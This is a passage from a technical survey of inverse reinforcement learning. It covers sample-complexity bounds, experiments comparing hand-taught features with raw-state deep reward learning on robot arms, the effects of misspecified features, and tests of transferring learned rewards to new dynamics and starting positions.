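The same exception hardly affects a learner that matches feature averages. If all states are equally likely, the exception changes the expert's feature average from 1 to 0.9999, so a learner that misses it and always takes the first action performs almost exactly as well as the expert. Theorem 3.2 therefore does not contradict the bound of Abbeel and Ng, even though both assume known features and linear rewards.

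Lazzati and colleagues considered two smoothness assumptions that might let a learner infer what the expert does in one state from what the expert does nearby. In the first, each action has similar features in neighbouring states. The lower bound still holds, because the expert may choose a different action in one of those states. In the second, the features of the expert's chosen action change smoothly from state to state. The learner can then copy the expert's choice from a neighbouring state, so it needs only enough samples to have one close to every state. That number can still be huge. For an arm with seven joints, sampling ten positions per joint would take ten million samples.

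If the learner already knows the expert's policy, including which states the expert visits, it only has to learn the dynamics. Theorem 3.3 then gives an upper bound that does not depend on the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of exploration episodes needed is at most

(H⁵d / ε²) × (d + log(1/δ))

An episode is one run through the environment, and H is the number of steps in it. When the number of features d is large, doubling it roughly quadruples the bound, while doubling H multiplies the bound by 32. The bound covers only environment samples, not the demonstrations the learner would need to find out the expert's policy. Lazzati and colleagues also point out that nobody could run the algorithm as written, partly because it may output an infinite set of rewards.

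### Grading rewards by compatibility

Lazzati and colleagues get round Theorem 3.2 by changing the goal. Instead of asking whether the expert is exactly optimal under a candidate reward r, they measure how far the expert falls short:

non-compatibility of r = (best possible expected total under r) − (expert's expected total under r)

Rewards in the feasible set score 0. To show why a graded score is useful, Lazzati and colleagues describe an expert choosing one meal. Her true rewards are 1 for a muffin, 0.99 for a cake and −1 for vegetable soup, so she always takes the muffin. A candidate reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake scores 0.01, while one that gives 1 to the soup and −1 to the other two scores 2. Neither candidate is in the feasible set, but the first is nearly right.

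The amount of data needed for this target does not depend on the number of states, because a rare exception changes the score only slightly. In the example with 10,000 states, a weight of 1 scores 0 if the expert always takes the first action and 0.0001 if there is one exception. A learner that misses the exception gets the score wrong by only 0.0001.

The CATY-IRL algorithm explores the environment and then checks candidate rewards one at a time. It estimates the expert's total reward under the candidate from the demonstrations and the best possible total from the exploration data, and accepts the candidate if the difference is below a chosen threshold. The table gives the upper bounds for n states, k actions and d features when the candidate could be any reward of the stated kind. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the terms for the probability of failure.

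| Setting | Demonstrations | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each state and action | H³nk/ε² | H³n²k/ε² |
| Reward linear in known features | H³d/ε² | H³n²k/ε² |
| Reward and dynamics both linear in known features | H³d/ε² | H⁵d²/ε² |

With 10,000 states, four actions and three features, assuming a linear reward lowers the bound on demonstrations by a factor of about 13,000. It doesn't change the bound on exploration, because a robot that knows what the reward depends on must still learn where its actions lead. Only the assumption about the dynamics removes the number of states from the exploration bound.

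The exploration figure for separate rewards is close to the best possible. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that can grade every reward needs at least on the order of (H³nk/ε²) × (n + log(1/δ)) episodes. For a single candidate reward, the n added to log(1/δ) disappears, so doubling the number of states doubles the minimum instead of roughly quadrupling it. This lower bound applies to exploration, not demonstrations. They give no equivalent bound for linear Markov decision processes, whose assumptions they consider too strong for many real applications. They also did not test the algorithm experimentally.

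A reward can also have a low score without being useful. A reward of zero everywhere always scores 0. In the meal example, a candidate that gives 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup scores 0.01, as good as the candidate that only swaps the muffin and the cake. The expert eats only muffins, so her demonstrations cannot show that she likes cake and hates soup.

### Counting the unknowns

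A rough count shows why a short list of features should reduce the number of demonstrations needed. If each of the three weights in the cup task can take one of ten levels, there are 1,000 possible rewards, and identifying one takes about 10 bits, or ten answers to yes-or-no questions. If the reward can instead take any of ten levels independently at each of 10,000 states, there are 10 to the power of 10,000 possible rewards, and identifying one takes about 33,000 bits.

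If the dynamics are known, only the expert's choices carry information about the reward. A choice among four actions carries at most 2 bits, so a 50-step demonstration supplies at most 100 bits. At that rate, learning the free rewards would take more than 300 demonstrations, while one could be enough to learn the three weights. Real demonstrations supply much less than the maximum, because most steps are predictable from earlier ones.

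The figure of 33,000 bits is too high for a neural network, which does not set each state's reward independently. A smooth network gives similar rewards to similar states, and a convolutional network applies the same filters all over the map. If the 10,000 states form a grid of 100 × 100 cells and the reward is constant within blocks of 10 × 10, only 100 values are unknown, and specifying them takes about 330 bits. This reduction depends on the assumed structure being right. For example, the penalty for holding a full cup over the desk may change abruptly at the edge of the laptop, and a smooth network would blur that change.

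Learning features can also require much less information than learning a separate reward for every state. If the right three features are in a library of a million candidates, choosing them takes about 57 bits and setting their weights takes another 10. But the demonstrations must provide this particular information, and more recordings of the same movement, with the elbow always high, would not.

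### Bounds for flexible function classes

The number of states or features is a poor measure of a network's complexity, so some recent bounds use general measures of how flexible a class of functions is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives such a bound for the GenPQR (Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward) method.

GenPQR starts from the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues described, in which the expert's policy fixes the reward except for a free function v of the state. To pin down v, the user supplies one fact about the reward in each state, for example that keeping the arm still always earns 0. In the formula of Cao and colleagues, with λ = 1, this gives

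v(s) = −log π(still|s) + γ × (expected value of v(s′) after keeping still)

There is now one equation and one unknown for each state. The method fits a classifier to predict the expert's actions, which gives log π. It then solves the equations approximately through a series of regressions and combines the results into a reward. It doesn't need to explore the environment, because the recorded transitions also show how the environment responds.

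Suppose there are N recorded transitions. Let c_π and c_Q be the complexities of the function classes used for the policy and the regressions, let p be the smallest probability that the expert or the fitted classifier gives to any action, and let b be the error that remains because the regression class cannot represent its targets. Under standard assumptions about the fitting, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error in the reward is at most

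C/(1 − γ) × (b + √(c_Q/N) + √(c_π/(pN)))

C measures how well the data cover the actions used to fix v and the states they lead to. The number of states appears nowhere, but several strong assumptions take its place:

- The expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known degree of randomness.
- The fact that the user supplies about the reward is true.
- The data cover the reference actions and the states that follow from them, so C is finite.
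- Every action has a probability of at least p. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0001 means that the policy term needs 100 times as many transitions, so a nearly deterministic expert is expensive to learn from.
- The regression class can nearly represent every target that the regressions produce, so b is small.

The reward the user supplies for keeping still is a particular concern in the cup example, because keeping still may be harmless in most places but bad when the cup is tilted over the laptop. If the user sets this reward to 0 everywhere, GenPQR recovers a shaped version of the true reward, which can mislead the robot once the dynamics change.

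In simulations with continuous states where the action used to fix v was rare, the method's mean squared error fell from 0.91 with 200 trajectories to 0.76 with 1,000. Something other than sampling error, such as the fitted policy or the regression class, was probably the main limit on accuracy, because otherwise five times as much data should have cut the squared error to about a fifth. In a separate test with 20 actions, the fact about the reward came from records of average outcomes instead of the reference action. With 5,000 of these extra trajectories, the error fell from 0.443 to 0.210 without any further demonstrations.

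*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also estimates the expert's policy first and then the reward, and gives a bound with a separate term for errors in the estimated policy. In both methods, these errors carry over into the reward.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse neural-network rewards directly in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*. They prove that their algorithm gets within ε of the best possible reward estimate in a number of steps that grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 256. The bound counts computation steps, not demonstrations. It applies to very wide two-layer networks, whose training is easier to analyse because they behave almost linearly near their starting weights. Such a network acts much like a weighted sum of fixed random features, so the theory leaves out most of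 the feature learning that end-to-end deep IRL is supposed to do.

### Worst-case bounds and trained networks

None of these results proves that, on an ordinary robot task, a deep network needs more demonstrations than a learner given a good list of features. Lazzati and colleagues' lower bounds apply to the hardest environments in a broad class, or to recovering every feasible reward. The upper bounds give a sufficient amount of data, which can be far more than a learner needs, as Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment showed.

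The gap between theory and practice is especially wide for neural networks. For standard architectures, the complexity measure in the GenPQR bound tends to grow at least as fast as the number of weights. With 10,000 weights and the roughly 2,000 transitions in the smallest GenPQR simulation, the term √(c_Q/N) is already about 2.2 before multiplying by C/(1 − γ), so the bound is useless for rewards between −1 and 1. Yet with that amount of data, GenPQR used neural networks to recover rewards that had a correlation of 0.66 with the true ones. Finn and colleagues likewise succeeded with a few dozen demonstrations per task on a real robot, helped by their extra penalties. The architecture, penalties and training procedure all make some rewards more likely to be learned than others, and a count of weights doesn't capture this.

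The theory provides even less guidance about situations outside the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's bound compares the learner with the expert under the original dynamics and starting conditions, and the GenPQR bound averages the reward error over the states and actions in the data. If the laptop stood in the same place in every demonstration, a network could satisfy either kind of guarantee by penalising that part of the desk, and the penalty would stay there when the laptop was moved. If the reward instead put a negative weight on closeness to the laptop, the penalty would move with the laptop, but only because the engineer who wrote that feature had already decided that the laptop mattered and its position on the desk did not.

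## Experiments comparing features with raw states on the same task

Training two learners on the same task, one with a list of features and the other with the raw state, can show how much harder the task is when the features must be learned. Wulfmeier and colleagues made this comparison in 2015 on two grid benchmarks with known true rewards.

### Grid worlds with ideal features

In Objectworld, coloured objects are scattered over a grid. A cell has a positive reward if it is within three cells of an object of the first colour and within two cells of an object of the second. If it meets only the first condition, its reward is negative. All other cells have zero reward. The feature-based learner receives the distance from each cell to the nearest object of each colour.

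In Binaryworld, every cell is red or blue. A cell's reward depends on how many cells are blue in the 3 × 3 block around it: positive for four, negative for five and zero for any other number. The features are the colours of those nine cells. On both benchmarks, the demonstrations followed the optimal policy, except that 30% of the actions were random.

Wulfmeier and colleagues attributed the raw-input network's need for additional demonstrations to its larger number of parameters. With more demonstrations, its results approached those of the network with features. They were arguing for deep networks, so they had no motive to exaggerate how many more demonstrations the raw-input network needed.

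However, the benchmarks calculate the true reward from these features, so the raw-input network could at best do equally well. Wulfmeier and colleagues' comparison therefore measures the disadvantage of learning features when perfect ones are already available. They point out that in real applications, condensing raw data such as images into features loses information.

The network's design may explain part of the gap in Objectworld. Its two layers of filters three cells wide let a cell's predicted reward depend on objects up to two cells away, but the true reward depends on objects up to three cells away. If the other three layers have filters one cell wide, as the description suggests, the network couldn't represent the reward exactly, however many demonstrations it had. Binaryworld doesn't have this problem, because a single filter covers the whole block.

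The same benchmarks show that the number of demonstrations needed depends on how well the learner suits the reward, even when every learner has the same features. In Objectworld, a Gaussian-process method learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and the deep network needed more to match it. The network did better in Binaryworld. The Gaussian process's smoothness assumption fails there, because changing one cell from red to blue can turn a positive reward negative. The Gaussian-process method therefore needed many more demonstrations to learn the rewards for the 2⁹ = 512 possible blocks, while the network learned the underlying pattern.

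### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

Researchers have also run experiments with the cup and the laptop on a real desk. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) introduced FERL, a method in which a person teaches a robot arm one feature at a time. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) extended FERL to rewards taught from scratch and compared both versions with end-to-end deep IRL.

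The person teaches a feature by recording feature traces, in which she moves the arm from a state where the feature's value is high to one where it is low, without letting the value rise on the way. To teach closeness to the laptop, she starts with the robot's hand directly above it and moves the hand away until the distance feels safe. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights. She never has to give a state a numerical value, which people do unreliably.

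A small neural network φ then learns to give each state a feature value. For any two states s and s′, the model's probability that s has the higher value is

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training raises this probability whenever s came before s′ in a trace. If φ gives 2 to a state above the laptop and 0 to a later state well clear of it, the probability is 0.88 and the loss, which is minus its logarithm, is 0.13. If φ gives both states the same value, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Every pair of states in a trace provides one comparison, so a trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 experiments, provides 465, and ten such traces provide 4,650.

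These comparisons order the states within each trace but don't align values across traces. The network could assign values that fall from 10 to 8 along one trace and from 3 to 0 along another, even though both started above the laptop. A second loss therefore pairs the starting states of different traces, and likewise their end states, and pushes the predicted probability for each pair towards one half. Ten traces give only 90 of these pairs, so Bobu and colleagues repeat them in the training data and give this second loss ten times the weight. If a feature has no steady path from highest to lowest, the person can label the ends of a trace with percentages of the feature's range.

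The learned features then go into a weighted sum. In the offline version, the robot starts with no features, the person teaches each one, and a few demonstrations set the weights through the maximum-entropy gradient. In the online version, the robot starts with an incomplete list of features, and the person pushes the arm when it moves badly. The software estimates how well the listed features explain the push. If they explain it poorly, the software requests traces for a new feature, then uses the original push to set that feature's weight.

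### Six tasks on a seven-joint arm

Bobu and colleagues ran the comparison on a seven-joint JACO arm. The raw state had 27 numbers, three coordinates for each joint and each of two objects. The deep IRL network mapped these to a reward through two layers of 128 units, and each FERL feature network had two layers of 64 units.

Each online task involved three features. The learners started with the tilt of the cup, a distractor with a true weight of zero, and one feature that mattered. The third feature mattered equally but was missing. Depending on the task, the missing feature was closeness to the laptop, height above the table, or a "proxemics" feature that keeps the hand away from a person and extends three times as far in front of them as to the side. Deep IRL also received the two known features, and its last layer combined them with what it had learned from the 27 coordinates. FERL had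 up to ten traces, plus the pushes, and deep IRL had up to ten demonstrations, which averaged 61 states each.

In the offline tasks, both methods started without features. The true reward depended on height above the table in the first task, on height and the laptop in the second, and on all three features in the third, with equal weights. The table lists the largest amounts of data. Its counts of recorded states are based on average lengths of 64 states per demonstration and 31 per trace.

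| Offline task | Deep IRL | FERL | Recorded states (deep IRL / FERL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 10 demonstrations | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 640 / 374 |
| Two features | 20 demonstrations | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 1,280 / 748 |
| Three features | 30 demonstrations | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 1,920 / 1,122 |

To make the demonstrations informative, Bobu and colleagues varied the starts and goals. They chose some demonstrations to isolate a single feature and others to show how the person trades features off. Near the laptop, for example, the arm has to go round it while staying low, but far from the laptop only the height matters.

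They used three measures. Reward accuracy is the mean squared error of the learned reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, on 10,000 states drawn from everywhere the arm can reach, many of them far from any recording. For behaviour accuracy, they planned trajectories under the learned reward between 100 random pairs of starts and goals, scored them with the true reward, and divided by the score of the best trajectory. Test probability is the likelihood that the learned reward assigns to 100 trajectories that are optimal under the true reward.

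### Where taught features won and where they didn't

When an expert taught the robot, FERL outperformed deep IRL on every measure in all three online tasks. FERL's reward error was lower at every amount of data (F(1, 595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001) and kept falling with more traces. Deep IRL's error showed no such trend between one and ten demonstrations and varied much more with the choice of demonstrations. Maps of the learned rewards showed that the deep IRL network had roughly located the laptop or the person but had not learned the right trade-off with the other feature.

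The advantage in behaviour was also statistically clear but much weaker (F(1, 596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001). This makes sense, because demonstrations that avoid the space above the laptop don't show how bad it is to be there. The learned penalty can be far from its true size, which counts as reward error, and still produce a good route round the laptop.

Offline, FERL did better than deep IRL on all three measures when the task had two or three features. With only the table feature, deep IRL learned a good reward once it had enough demonstrations, and it matched FERL on behaviour and test probability. Across all three tasks, the difference in behaviour was not significant. It became significant when Bobu and colleagues dropped the one-feature task and tested again (F(1, 397) = 5.75). They report a p-value of 0.0097, but that F statistic corresponds to about 0.017. Choosing the tasks after seeing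 the first result weakens the evidence further.

Despite their small p-values, the significance tests show only that FERL's advantage holds across samples from the same recordings, not that it would hold for other teachers, robots or tasks. For each online task, the experts recorded 20 traces and 20 demonstrations, and each run drew a random subset. Two subsets of ten share five recordings on average, so the runs are far from independent.

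Twelve novices, all with technical backgrounds, then taught the three features in a simulator, dragging the arm with a mouse because the pandemic prevented sessions with the real robot. Each gave ten traces per feature, and the resulting features were much closer to the experts' than to untrained networks. In the online tasks, where only one feature came from a novice and the others were exact, FERL still performed much better than deep IRL, even though deep IRL had an expert's demonstrations from the physical arm.

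FERL's advantage over deep IRL disappeared offline, where novices taught every feature. Bobu and colleagues found no significant difference in reward accuracy between the two methods. They ask readers to interpret this cautiously, because the mouse made it hard to judge distances in three dimensions and the deep network had better data. The result is still informative because a weighted sum cannot repair a badly taught feature, so its errors carry over into the reward however good the demonstrations are.

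### How much of the gap is due to raw input

Bobu and colleagues concede that deep IRL's sensitivity to the choice of demonstrations might disappear with more data, and their only objection is that collecting it would burden the person. Their experiments do not show how much more data deep IRL needs than the feature-based method, because the deep network never caught up within ten demonstrations in the online tasks.

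They matched the budgets by number of recorded states, which gave deep IRL more data. FERL had slightly more recordings in the offline tasks, with 33 against 30 for three features. The recordings also differ in content. A trace for the laptop feature begins right above the laptop, where no sensible demonstration goes, and it also gives the learner a ranking that places this state above all the later ones. A demonstration shows only that the trajectory as a whole is good. Bobu and colleagues give these differences as reasons why traces help. Another reason they give is that each set of traces concerns one feature, whereas the learner has to work out from a demonstration both what matters and how much.

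The comparison therefore changes both the form of the reward and the kind of human input. A cleaner test would also train the deep network on the ordered pairs from the traces, or give both methods the same demonstrations and only one of them the true features, but Bobu and colleagues did neither. Their results are good evidence for asking people about features directly, but weaker evidence that deep IRL did badly because of raw input.

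The teacher also gave the robot information that a count of states leaves out. By recording separate traces for the table, the laptop and the person, she told it that three things mattered and which traces belonged to each. The true reward was a weighted sum of those three features, so the restricted learner had the right form by construction, as in the grid benchmarks. None of the six tasks included an interaction between features, such as a full cup mattering more near the laptop.

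A better deep baseline might have narrowed the gap. The network was small, and Bobu and colleagues tried only a few settings for each method. They describe an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, but not the two additional penalties that Finn and colleagues had needed. At each training step, they compared the demonstration with a single planned trajectory between the same start and goal, rather than a broad sample. FERL used the same kind of planned trajectories, but it had at most three weights to fit. The deep network's reward function could stay wrong for many states because neither the demonstration nor the planned trajectory passed through them.

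The deep network baseline did learn something useful from the demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues also fitted weights to between one and ten random features, each computed by an untrained network. The deep network consistently did better than these, so a short list of features helps only if it contains the right ones.

### Raw states that were already processed

The feature networks also had trouble with raw input. Bobu and colleagues originally wanted to add the nine numbers that describe the hand's orientation to the 27 coordinates. With all 36 inputs, the networks often relied on accidental correlations between position and orientation. Quality fell sharply for the proxemics feature and for a laptop feature tested with the laptop in a new place. In the main experiments, the researchers therefore trained each feature on positions only or orientations only, whichever was relevant.

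The researchers also tried to automate the choice between positions and orientations as inputs. Their software trained one network on each, using half of the traces, and kept whichever network better predicted the other half. It picked the right inputs in about 85% of experiments. This lowered the average error, but the results became more variable because the feature got worse when the software picked the wrong inputs.

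Even from the 27 coordinates, the network learned only the rough shape of one feature, which penalised the hand for being above either of two objects or, to a lesser extent, between them. It learned the detail as well when it received only the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects.

The most compact description of the scene would be seven joint angles and six object coordinates, since everything else can be calculated from them. But a network given only the angles would have had to learn the geometry first. Bobu and colleagues calculated the joint positions in advance because this substantially improved both data efficiency and the quality of the features. The deep IRL baseline received the same processed positions, without the irrelevant orientations, so the choice of coordinates had already built a good deal of an engineer's knowledge into its "raw" states.

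### When the feature list is wrong

The experiments so far compare raw states with correct, or at least deliberately taught, features. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied what happens when the feature list leaves out what the person cares about. Twelve people guided the same model of robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The reward had three features: efficient movement, height above the table and closeness to the laptop.

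Their method adds a factor β to the maximum-entropy model and estimates it together with the feature weights:

p(τ) is proportional to exp(β R(τ))

A β of zero means the demonstration gives no information about the weights, and a large β means the person's movement is close to optimal under those weights. The method fixes the length of the weight vector at 1, because otherwise doubling the weights would have the same effect as doubling β. If no weights give a high β, the list of features is probably missing something.

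This worked when the instructions were to keep away from the laptop. Ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. It also worked when people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that no listed feature measured. Confidence was low for every set of weights, so the robot could have stopped to ask for help.

With a different starting position, the method drew a wrong conclusion from the same instruction. Some people's routes round their own bodies also happened to pass well clear of the laptop, and from one such demonstration the method inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Others took a short path that ignored the laptop, and these demonstrations correctly produced low confidence. Pooling all twelve demonstrations lowered the confidence, but the method still slightly favoured the laptop. A robot that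 learned this reward would avoid the laptop and might pass close to the person when the two were in different directions.

A listed feature can also be badly defined. The table feature added up the cup's height over the whole trajectory, so the optimal movement was to drop straight to the table and then slide along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. One such demonstration looked like poor execution and left several sets of weights plausible, although all twelve demonstrations together identified the right one. Features are supposed to reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but an engineer's definition that doesn't match how people think about a task can increase it.

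Bobu and colleagues then had twelve more participants correct the arm by pushing it while it worked. In two of the four tasks, the participants were correcting something that the robot's features did not cover. For example, the robot might have a feature for height but none for tilt. When a person twists the cup upright, the push also moves the robot's hand up or down a little, and a standard learner treats this as a correction to the height. The arm then starts to oscillate, and the person has to undo the unintended changes.

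Scaling down the update when β was low reduced this harm. In the tasks with a missing feature, the resulting trajectories were significantly closer to the desired ones in feature values (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. When no feature was missing, the two learners did equally well. Smaller updates helped the learner avoid learning something false, but it still could not learn to keep the cup upright, so the person would have to keep correcting the tilt by hand.

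FERL's online version uses this kind of confidence estimate to decide when to request traces, so it has the same weakness. If a missing feature is correlated with a listed one, the listed feature explains the push well enough that the software never requests traces for the missing one.

Switching to a neural network does not remove the problem. Bobu and colleagues stress that any model can fail to capture a person's reasons. They expect the failure to be harder to detect in a more flexible model, because such a model can represent a reward that explains almost any single input. A deep network on raw coordinates, trained only on the routes that avoided both the body and the laptop, would have no more basis than the weighted sum for picking the body. However, later demonstrations in which the body and the laptop are far apart could correct the network. That correction is impossible when the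 feature list omits the person's position, as it was in the coffee example, where the list omitted the phone.

A hand-made signal also fell short in a more recent touch-based task. *TaRL* (2026) describes rewards learned from demonstrations recorded with touch sensors. In a simulated nut-threading task, an agent learned more efficiently with such a reward than with a hand-written touch reward, which did not distinguish good movements from bad ones once the robot had grasped the object. The developers ran this test themselves. It is not a comparison with IRL on features, because the hand-written reward was fixed. Fitting its weights would have helped only if at least one of its terms differed between a good turn of the nut and a bad one.

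## Experiments that reuse a learned reward in a new setting

To test reward transfer, researchers freeze a learned reward and discard the policy trained alongside it. They then train a new policy on that reward in another setting and score the new policy with the true reward.

Three comparisons make a low score easier to interpret. Training a policy on the true reward in the new setting shows what score is possible. Running the old policy unchanged in the new setting shows whether the change matters. Training a new policy on the learned reward in the original setting shows whether the finished reward can train a policy from scratch at all.

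### Moved walls and disabled legs

Fu and colleagues ran the best-known tests of this kind in 2017. They began with random environments of 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one state. Adversarial IRL with a state-only reward recovered this reward up to a constant. When the transition probabilities changed, a policy trained on the learned state-only reward was still optimal, while a policy trained on a reward that also depended on actions did only slightly better than random choice.

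Two simulated control tasks followed. In the first, a point had to reach a target in a small maze, going round the left side of a wall during training and round the right side at test time. In the second, a four-legged robot called the ant learned to run forwards, and Fu and colleagues then disabled and shrank two of its front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

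| What the test reused | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| State-only reward from adversarial IRL | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Reward on states and actions from adversarial IRL | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| State-only reward from an earlier adversarial design | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Old policy from generative adversarial imitation learning | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the point to take its old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, while with the alternatives it did not move forwards at all. But the ant's score with the state-only reward was only 41% of its score with the true reward, and Fu and colleagues do not report how much the five runs varied.

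Restricting the reward to states also lowered scores on all four imitation benchmarks, where nothing changes between training and testing. On the half-cheetah, a simulated runner, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840.

These results are good evidence for separating the reward from the shaping, but little evidence about whether a deep reward would transfer as well, because the part that transferred was not a deep network. Fu and colleagues explain in an appendix that they used a linear function for the reward term g and a two-layer network only for the shaping term h, which they discarded before transfer. A weighted sum of the state variables may be enough for the ant if one of them is its forward speed.

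The same appendix describes another obstacle to reusing a reward. The discriminator only has to distinguish the expert's steps from those of the current policy. By the end of training, the policy no longer makes its early mistakes, and the network may no longer give them a low reward, even though a new policy will start by making them. Fu and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, built the reward from an ensemble of the discriminators that arise during training. Their discriminators take as input a learned representation that holds as little information about the dynamics as possible, which lets the reward depend on actions. They report higher returns than earlier adversarial methods on four simulated tasks with changed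 dynamics.

### Later evidence on the same tests

Other researchers reused the maze and ant environments in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which described the 2017 method as the only one known to show that a learned reward helps with transfer in continuous control.

*f-IRL* (2020) reports a much better score on the disabled ant: 232.5, or 74% of the true reward's score. Its method fits the reward so that the learner's distribution over states matches the expert's. The improvement may be real, but the comparison is unfair because 232.5 comes from the best single training run, with up to 50 demonstrations, while the 130.3 listed for adversarial IRL is identical to the 2017 average over five runs. The paper seems to copy the older numbers instead of repeating the experiment. It also lists −29.9 for the old imitation policy on the ant, which is the 2017 score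 for the maze.

Two theoretical papers re-examine when such transfer should work. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition on the transition probability matrix P for a state-only reward to transfer to all dynamics. As the discount factor approaches 1, P − I must have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. This means that only a constant function of the state can have an expected next value equal to its current value in every state. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that conditions derived for a fully known expert policy cannot guarantee transfer when the learner has only demonstrations. The ant experiment is closer to this second case, since its learner had only recordings.

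### Why the reward can be flat away from the demonstrations

A reward can also transfer badly when the dynamics stay the same and only the start or goal positions change. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *BC-IRL* with a point that moves on a plane towards a goal at the centre. The four demonstrations each start in a different corner, so their paths form an X.

Maximum-entropy fitting stops once the model visits each state as often as the expert does. A narrow band of high reward along the X, with a low, flat reward everywhere else, is enough to produce that match, and so is a reward that rises steadily towards the centre from every direction. Both rewards lead an agent starting in a corner along the demonstrated paths, and the objective does little to favour the second.

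The difference appears when an agent starts between two arms of the X, where the reward is flat. Every small step there earns about the same, so the agent can't tell which way to go. A reward equal to a weight times the distance to the goal could not have a ridge, because all points at the same distance would earn the same. A network that takes in raw coordinates has no such restriction. Szot and colleagues describe the resulting rewards as overfitting to the demonstrations. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) describes a related kind of overfitting, in which the reward picks up accidental correlations because the demonstrations are scarce or come from mixed sources.

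### Training the reward through the policy update

In each round, BC-IRL (behavioural cloning IRL) updates the policy with a step of ordinary reinforcement learning on the current reward. It then compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's and changes the reward so that the next update would bring them closer.

Write θ for the policy's parameters, ψ for the reward's parameters and α for the size of the policy's step. In the simplest version, the policy update is

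θ′ = θ + α × (average of G × ∇ log π(a|s) over the policy's own steps)

Here G is the discounted total of the learned rewards that follow the action. An action with a high G becomes more likely. The loss is the average squared difference between the new policy's action and the expert's in the demonstrated states:

L = average of (π′(s) − a)² over the demonstrations

The loss does not mention the reward, but θ′ depends on G, and G depends on ψ. The chain rule therefore gives

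∂L/∂ψ = (average of 2(π′(s) − a) × ∂π′(s)/∂θ′) × ∂θ′/∂ψ

This changes the reward even in states the expert never visited, as a small example shows. Suppose the policy has one parameter θ, its average step to the right in every state, with a random spread of 1. It starts at θ = 0, and the expert's demonstrated step is 1. Far from the demonstrations, the agent tries a step of +1 and reaches state X, then a step of −1 and reaches state Y. With α = 0.1, the update gives θ′ = 0.05 × (R(X) − R(Y)). If both rewards start at zero, θ′ is 0 and the loss is 1. The derivative of the loss is −0.1 with respect to R(X) and +0.1 with respect to R(Y), so the algorithm raises the reward of X and lowers the reward of Y.

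In this example, the reward at X rises only because the policy moves the same way everywhere, so that reward would be wrong if stepping right were a mistake near X. A real policy network can act differently in different states, but the learned reward still depends on how the network generalises between them. That generalisation acts as a structural prior, even though no one specified features by hand.

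In their experiments, Szot and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They took one policy step for each change to the reward, without resetting the policy. The method works only with algorithms whose policy update uses the reward directly, which excludes some that need fewer environment samples.

### The point-mass test

For the test, Szot and colleagues moved the starting positions to areas that did not overlap with the original ones. The four demonstrations had five time steps each, about 20 in total, while the agent used 5 million environment steps to learn the reward and another 5 million to train the new policy. The table shows the final distance to the goal for new policies trained on each finished reward, averaged over three seeds. According to their formula, this distance is squared.

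| Method | Original starts | New starts |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| Exact maximum entropy | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

The exact method divides the plane into cells and computes Z over all of them, so poor sampling cannot explain its result. But its reward did nearly as badly from the original starting points, and guided cost learning failed in both settings, so neither result measures generalisation alone. f-IRL's performance worsened most clearly, from 0.08 to 1.04.

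The adversarial IRL average of 0.53 ± 0.78 probably combines one poor seed with two good ones. Szot and colleagues call the ± figures standard errors, but three non-negative numbers that average 0.53 cannot have a standard error above 0.53. The 0.78 is presumably the standard deviation across seeds, which would mean that one seed finished at about 1.43 and the other two averaged about 0.08, the same as from the original starts. The same calculation for exact maximum entropy gives one seed at about 1.08 and two almost exactly at the goal. On this reading, the rewards usually worked from new starts but sometimes failed badly.

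Training for 15 million steps in the new setting, three times as many as before, also removed most of the gap for adversarial IRL's reward, leaving 0.08 ± 0.01. All the demonstrations end at the goal, so the centre of the X has a high reward, and an agent that explores for long enough will find it. In the three-state example, by contrast, further training could not help because the best policy under the shaped copy was wrong. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error in a new setting: mistakes in the reward learned from the demonstrations, and limited data about what actions do in that setting. A flat reward makes the second problem worse because the agent needs more environment samples, even if the reward's highest point is nearly right.

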